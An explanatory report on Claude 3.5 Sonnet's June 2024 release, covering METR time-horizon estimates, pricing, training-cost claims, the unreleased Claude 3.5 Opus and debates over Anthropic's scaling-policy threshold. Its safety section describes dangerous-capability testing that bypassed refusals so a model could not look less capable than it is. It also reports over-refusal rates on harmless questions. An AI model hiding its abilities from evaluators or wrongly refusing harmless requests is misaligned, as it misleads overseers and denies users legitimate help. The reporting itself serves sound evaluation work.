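The confidence interval for GPT-4o's 9.2-minute time horizon runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction as common. If that also holds for the other two models, the range is about 9 to 36 minutes for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3 to 13 minutes for Claude 3 Opus.

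These ranges overlap, but the ranking is more certain than the overlap suggests. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, as with the exam questions. Kwa and colleagues found that this makes different models' errors highly correlated.

METR has since published a second version of its measurements, with 228 tasks and different testing software. It puts GPT-4o's time horizon at 5 or 6 minutes, depending on the software, with confidence intervals of 3 to 10 and 3 to 12 minutes. Comparing the June model's old figure of 18 minutes with GPT-4o's new one would make a twofold lead look threefold. Changing the software alone lowered GPT-4o's time horizon on the original tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

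In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which had affected the newest models most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit irrelevant to the models of 2024.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, where the June model has no lead over GPT-4o: 5.9 minutes for the June model, 6.0 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Opus. They took the results from the benchmark's official collection instead of running the tests themselves, so the scaffolds may differ, as they do for the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published.

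The times are also less reliable. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues used developers' estimates and counted every fix in the "under 15 minutes" group as taking about four minutes. When four people attempted such fixes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The low figure makes all three models' time horizons too short, especially that of Opus, the weakest.

METR's own runs also favour the June model over GPT-4o in another report, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which covers 83 tasks that take people between five minutes and eight hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes. METR judged it to be on a par with the June model and significantly better than GPT-4o. The 30-minute figure is not comparable with the June model's 18 minutes, because METR used a different selection of tasks.

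METR compared the models on six of the RE-Bench research problems. In its summary, it ranks DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, very slightly ahead of GPT-4o and substantially behind the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in the report, METR ranks DeepSeek-V3 below GPT-4o, so the order of the weaker models is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over them is clearer, although it is based on only six problems.

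## How a cheaper model overtook the flagship, and what that signalled

At the prices Willison listed on launch day, a job with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, such as a short analysis of a twenty-page contract, cost $0.30 on Claude 3 Opus, $0.08 on GPT-4o and $0.06 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For work that either succeeds or fails, the cost of each success matters more. If the June model and Opus used the same number of tokens per problem in Anthropic's internal coding test, where they solved 64% and 38%, each attempt cost five times as much with Opus, and each solved problem cost

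5 × 64 / 38 ≈ 8.4

times as much. Anthropic did not publish token counts, and a model working in a loop can use far more tokens than another on the same problem. If the June model used twice as many as Opus, the ratio would fall to about 4.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, found it hard to see why anyone would still pay five times as much for Opus. Anthropic's own human raters preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus in all thirteen categories that the company reported, from 52% of comparisons on harmlessness to 82% on law.

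### A new middle tier against an old top tier

Claude 3.5 Sonnet belonged to a newer generation than Claude 3 Opus, so its lead does not show that a smaller model had beaten a larger one built with the same methods. Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus, which would have allowed that comparison. Within the Claude 3 generation, the larger Opus beat Sonnet on all eight text benchmarks and two of the five image benchmarks, and trailed by at most 0.6 points on the other three.

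Anthropic had intended something like this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that each generation should improve the trade-off between intelligence, speed and cost. In the launch post, Anthropic said it aimed to improve that trade-off substantially "every few months".

Anthropic had already reported in March 2024 that Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model, matched or beat the older Claude 2 on most text tasks. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Google similarly described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as broadly level with its previous top model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and later reported that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks.

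The longer-term decline in model size and price is steeper. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, while a model with 3.8 billion did so in 2024. The price of that level of performance fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents.

Later Claude models repeated this pattern less clearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, beat both the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on coding, but scored 41.6% on GPQA, against 50.4% for Opus. A plausible explanation is that extra training can teach a small model to program well, while broad scientific knowledge depends more on size. In METR's older data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes and Claude Opus 4.1 had 114, which is close to a tie because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

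When both models have the same version number, the larger one still tends to score higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 points on the group's index and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 146.4, again with overlapping intervals. Opus 4.5 also came out eight weeks later, which may explain part of the difference.

By April 2026 Anthropic's strongest model was no longer an Opus model but Mythos, which it had not released, so customers comparing tiers could see only part of the range. The company conceded that its new Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It planned to use Opus 4.7 to test safeguards against cyberattacks before any broad release of Mythos-class models.

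### What Anthropic disclosed about the cause

On launch day, Anthropic explained almost nothing about how it had built the model. Its president, Daniela Amodei, declined to discuss the model's size or training with Goldman, calling such details "magic research secret sauce". The launch post said only one thing about training data, which was that Anthropic does not train its models on what users submit unless they give explicit permission.

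Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers use examples, human ratings and automatic scoring to shape how it answers. When Fridman asked which stage explained the step from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5, Dario Amodei replied that separate teams improve every stage and that Anthropic combines all their advances in a new model. By his account, the improvement had no single cause, but he did not say how much each stage contributed.

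The most specific statement came in January 2025, when Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". He added that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. That would rule out distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, including distillation from Claude 3 Opus. Outsiders cannot check this claim.

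Amodei did not specify which Claude 3.5 Sonnet he meant. He said it was trained nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly late January to late April 2024. Those dates fit the June model, whose training data ends in April 2024, but they don't confirm that he meant it.

In the same essay, Amodei gives a general explanation. Researchers regularly find "compute multipliers", improvements that produce the same result with less computation. A twofold multiplier lets a company train a $10 million model for $5 million. Most are small, around 1.2, but a few reach 10. Amodei guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold per year.

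At that rate, the three and a half months between the launches of Opus and the June model would give a factor of 4^(3.5/12), or about 1.5, which looks too small to explain how a mid-sized model overtook a much larger one. Anthropic may have improved faster than the general trend, settled on the methods for Opus long before releasing it, or used more computation on the June model than "mid-sized" suggests.

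### Size, computation and price

A model can be cheap to run even if it took a lot of computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The trained model then takes about 2 × *N* operations to produce each token. Halving the parameters and doubling the training tokens therefore leaves the training computation unchanged but halves the computation for each token the model produces.

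Past a certain ratio of text to parameters, this wastes some training computation, because a larger model would have learned more from the same amount. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the waste is worthwhile for a company with many users, and gives GPT-4o and Llama as examples. Anthropic probably did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it has not confirmed this.

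Outside estimates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size are guesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests around 400 billion parameters, based on the price, an assumed profit margin and how little the model slowed down on long texts. It estimates that the leading models of late 2024 were probably close to a tenth the size of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Price is an unreliable guide to size, however. Anthropic charged $4 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, more than three times the price of Claude 3 Haiku.

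Estimates of training computation are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3 Opus, and the database *Compute-intensive models* gives about 3.65 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures come from benchmark scores, so they cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher.

The guesses at least fit Amodei's account of the cost. Training a model of 400 billion parameters with 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations would use about 15 trillion tokens. The training run would cost about $50 million on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for an assumed $2 an hour.

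Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, AI companies put the savings into smarter models rather than spending less, because smarter models are so valuable. In a May 2024 interview, before the release, he had described doing "more with less" as part of Anthropic's culture, but he also told TIME, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024), that the company would need a lot of computing power and was going to get more.

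### Why Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared

Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for later in 2024. In November, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that, as far as the company knew, it still planned to release the model, but he gave no date. Anthropic's next Opus release was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus existed but had disappointed, in a story republished as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. One of its anonymous sources said the model did better than Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and how much it cost to build and run. Anthropic had by then removed mentions of the model from parts of its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only models that were available and had benchmark results.

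Patel and colleagues gave a rival account a month later. They wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and improved as much as expected for its size, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to train "the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet", the October model. The large model wrote training examples and helped score the smaller model's answers. In their view, Anthropic had little reason to sell an expensive model when it could pass on much of the benefit through a cheap one.

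Understanding AI pointed out that the two accounts agree on the main fact, that Anthropic trained the model and chose not to sell it, and that both explanations could be true. If the model had been dramatically better, Anthropic could have charged a high price for it, as OpenAI did with its new $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. This is a good argument that Anthropic wasn't holding back a spectacular model, but weaker evidence that the model fell short of Anthropic's forecasts, since a model can improve as much as expected and still be too expensive to sell.

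Amodei's statement that no larger model was involved seems to contradict Patel and colleagues. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated it as a denial of the Claude 3.5 Opus story. But the two accounts may not conflict, because Amodei described training from early 2024, while Patel and colleagues described later work on the October model. Neither account gives Claude 3.5 Opus a role in the June model, so it does not help explain how that model overtook Claude 3 Opus.

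### A stronger model below the testing threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules that tie safety measures to how dangerous a model could be. In June 2024, it required the company to run its full set of risk tests when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles the computation and its methods become 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute triples, which is too small an increase to require the tests.

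Anthropic said that the June model fell below the fourfold threshold, although it was better than Opus, the last model to go through the full tests. The company did not publish the size of the increase or its calculation. The outside estimates above differ by a factor of 2.3, but they are too rough to confirm the claim and leave out improvements in method.

The company tested the model anyway, citing commitments it had made to the White House, the G7 and the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The tests covered three areas:

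- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic tested the model's knowledge and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks.
- For cybersecurity, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems.
- For autonomy, it had to write code that passed a set of checks, much as in the internal coding test.

Anthropic set a warning level for each area in advance. If the model had exceeded one, a council of the official responsible for the policy, the heads of testing and outside experts would have decided whether to test further or add protections. Because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can look less capable than it is, the testers also used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. They acknowledged that the results might still understate the model's abilities.

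Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3 Opus in the risk-related areas but stayed below the warning levels. Anthropic classed it at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the level for models it judges to pose no risk of catastrophic harm. The next level, ASL-3, requires stricter protections. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with its American counterpart.

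Critics objected that outsiders could verify very little of this. The addendum contains no scores from the three risk areas and no findings from the British institute, and Google had published much more about Gemini 1.5. Some also doubted that the institute could get past the model's refusals, since Anthropic described its own techniques for this as internal.

The addendum also reports how often the models refuse requests, so the complaint that Anthropic had published only measures of ability was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refused 96.4% of the toxic requests in one collection, compared with 92.0% for Opus. It wrongly refused 1.7% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 8.3% for Opus. These figures are useful for judging everyday behaviour, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

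Critics also raised a more technical objection to the threshold itself. The June model had far outscored Opus on the internal coding test, and Anthropic used a similar test to look for dangerous autonomy. If ability in a risk-related area could rise that much without triggering the full tests, they argued, a factor of four was too high. They suggested that Anthropic also predict such scores in advance and reconsider the threshold whenever a model beat the prediction.

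Part of the disagreement was about what effective compute means for a small model trained on a great deal of text. One method multiplies the computation actually used by an efficiency factor, so all the extra training counts. Another estimates how much computation a model of the ideal size would have needed to perform equally well, which gives a lower figure. Anthropic did not say which it used.

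The choice of which earlier model to compare against could matter over several releases. Suppose a company triples its computation to train a small, cheap model that only matches its old flagship, then triples it again for a large new one. Each increase is below the rule's fourfold threshold, but together they amount to a ninefold increase. The rule would require full tests of the second model only if the company compares it with the last fully tested model, not the latest release.

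Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. The new version kept the factor of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in risk-related areas, which answers part of the objection. It also required a full assessment once a model had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. This rule would not have required one for the June model, which came out less than four months after Opus.

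A fixed limit on training compute does not depend on how much better a model is than its predecessor. The EU's AI Act, for example, singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and outside estimates put both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet above that. But such a limit can miss a capable model that a company has trained efficiently.

### Whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier

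Anthropic's founders had warned that competition between AI companies could push them to neglect safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had the impression after talking to Dario Amodei that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others recalled hearing similar things around 2022. To them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked like a breach of that understanding.

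Anthropic's employees replied that the company had never made such a promise. They said it had treated the risk of speeding up the race as one of several considerations, and had held back its first Claude model because of it. When someone asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had already been noticeably ahead.

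In a launch statement printed by Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic said the June model had surpassed GPT-4o, every Gemini model and Claude Opus, so the company could hardly argue that it had not advanced the frontier. Outside measurements support a smaller advance. Epoch AI's index ranks the June model first at its release, but its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance.

The release's effect on competitors is harder to judge. Some commentators thought OpenAI and Google were already moving as fast as they could, so another strong model would change little. Others expected any new leader to put more pressure on its rivals and make them a little less careful. Neither group had direct evidence of how the release affected those companies' plans.

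No published commitment supports the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. The company's scaling policy is evidence against it, because the policy ties release decisions to the harm a model could do, regardless of what competitors have released. Anthropic adopted that principle so that it could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival, but the principle also gives it no reason to hold back a model merely for being the best available. The remaining complaint is about candour, because people close to the company believed in a restraint that it had never put in writing, and Anthropic did little in public to correct them before the launch.
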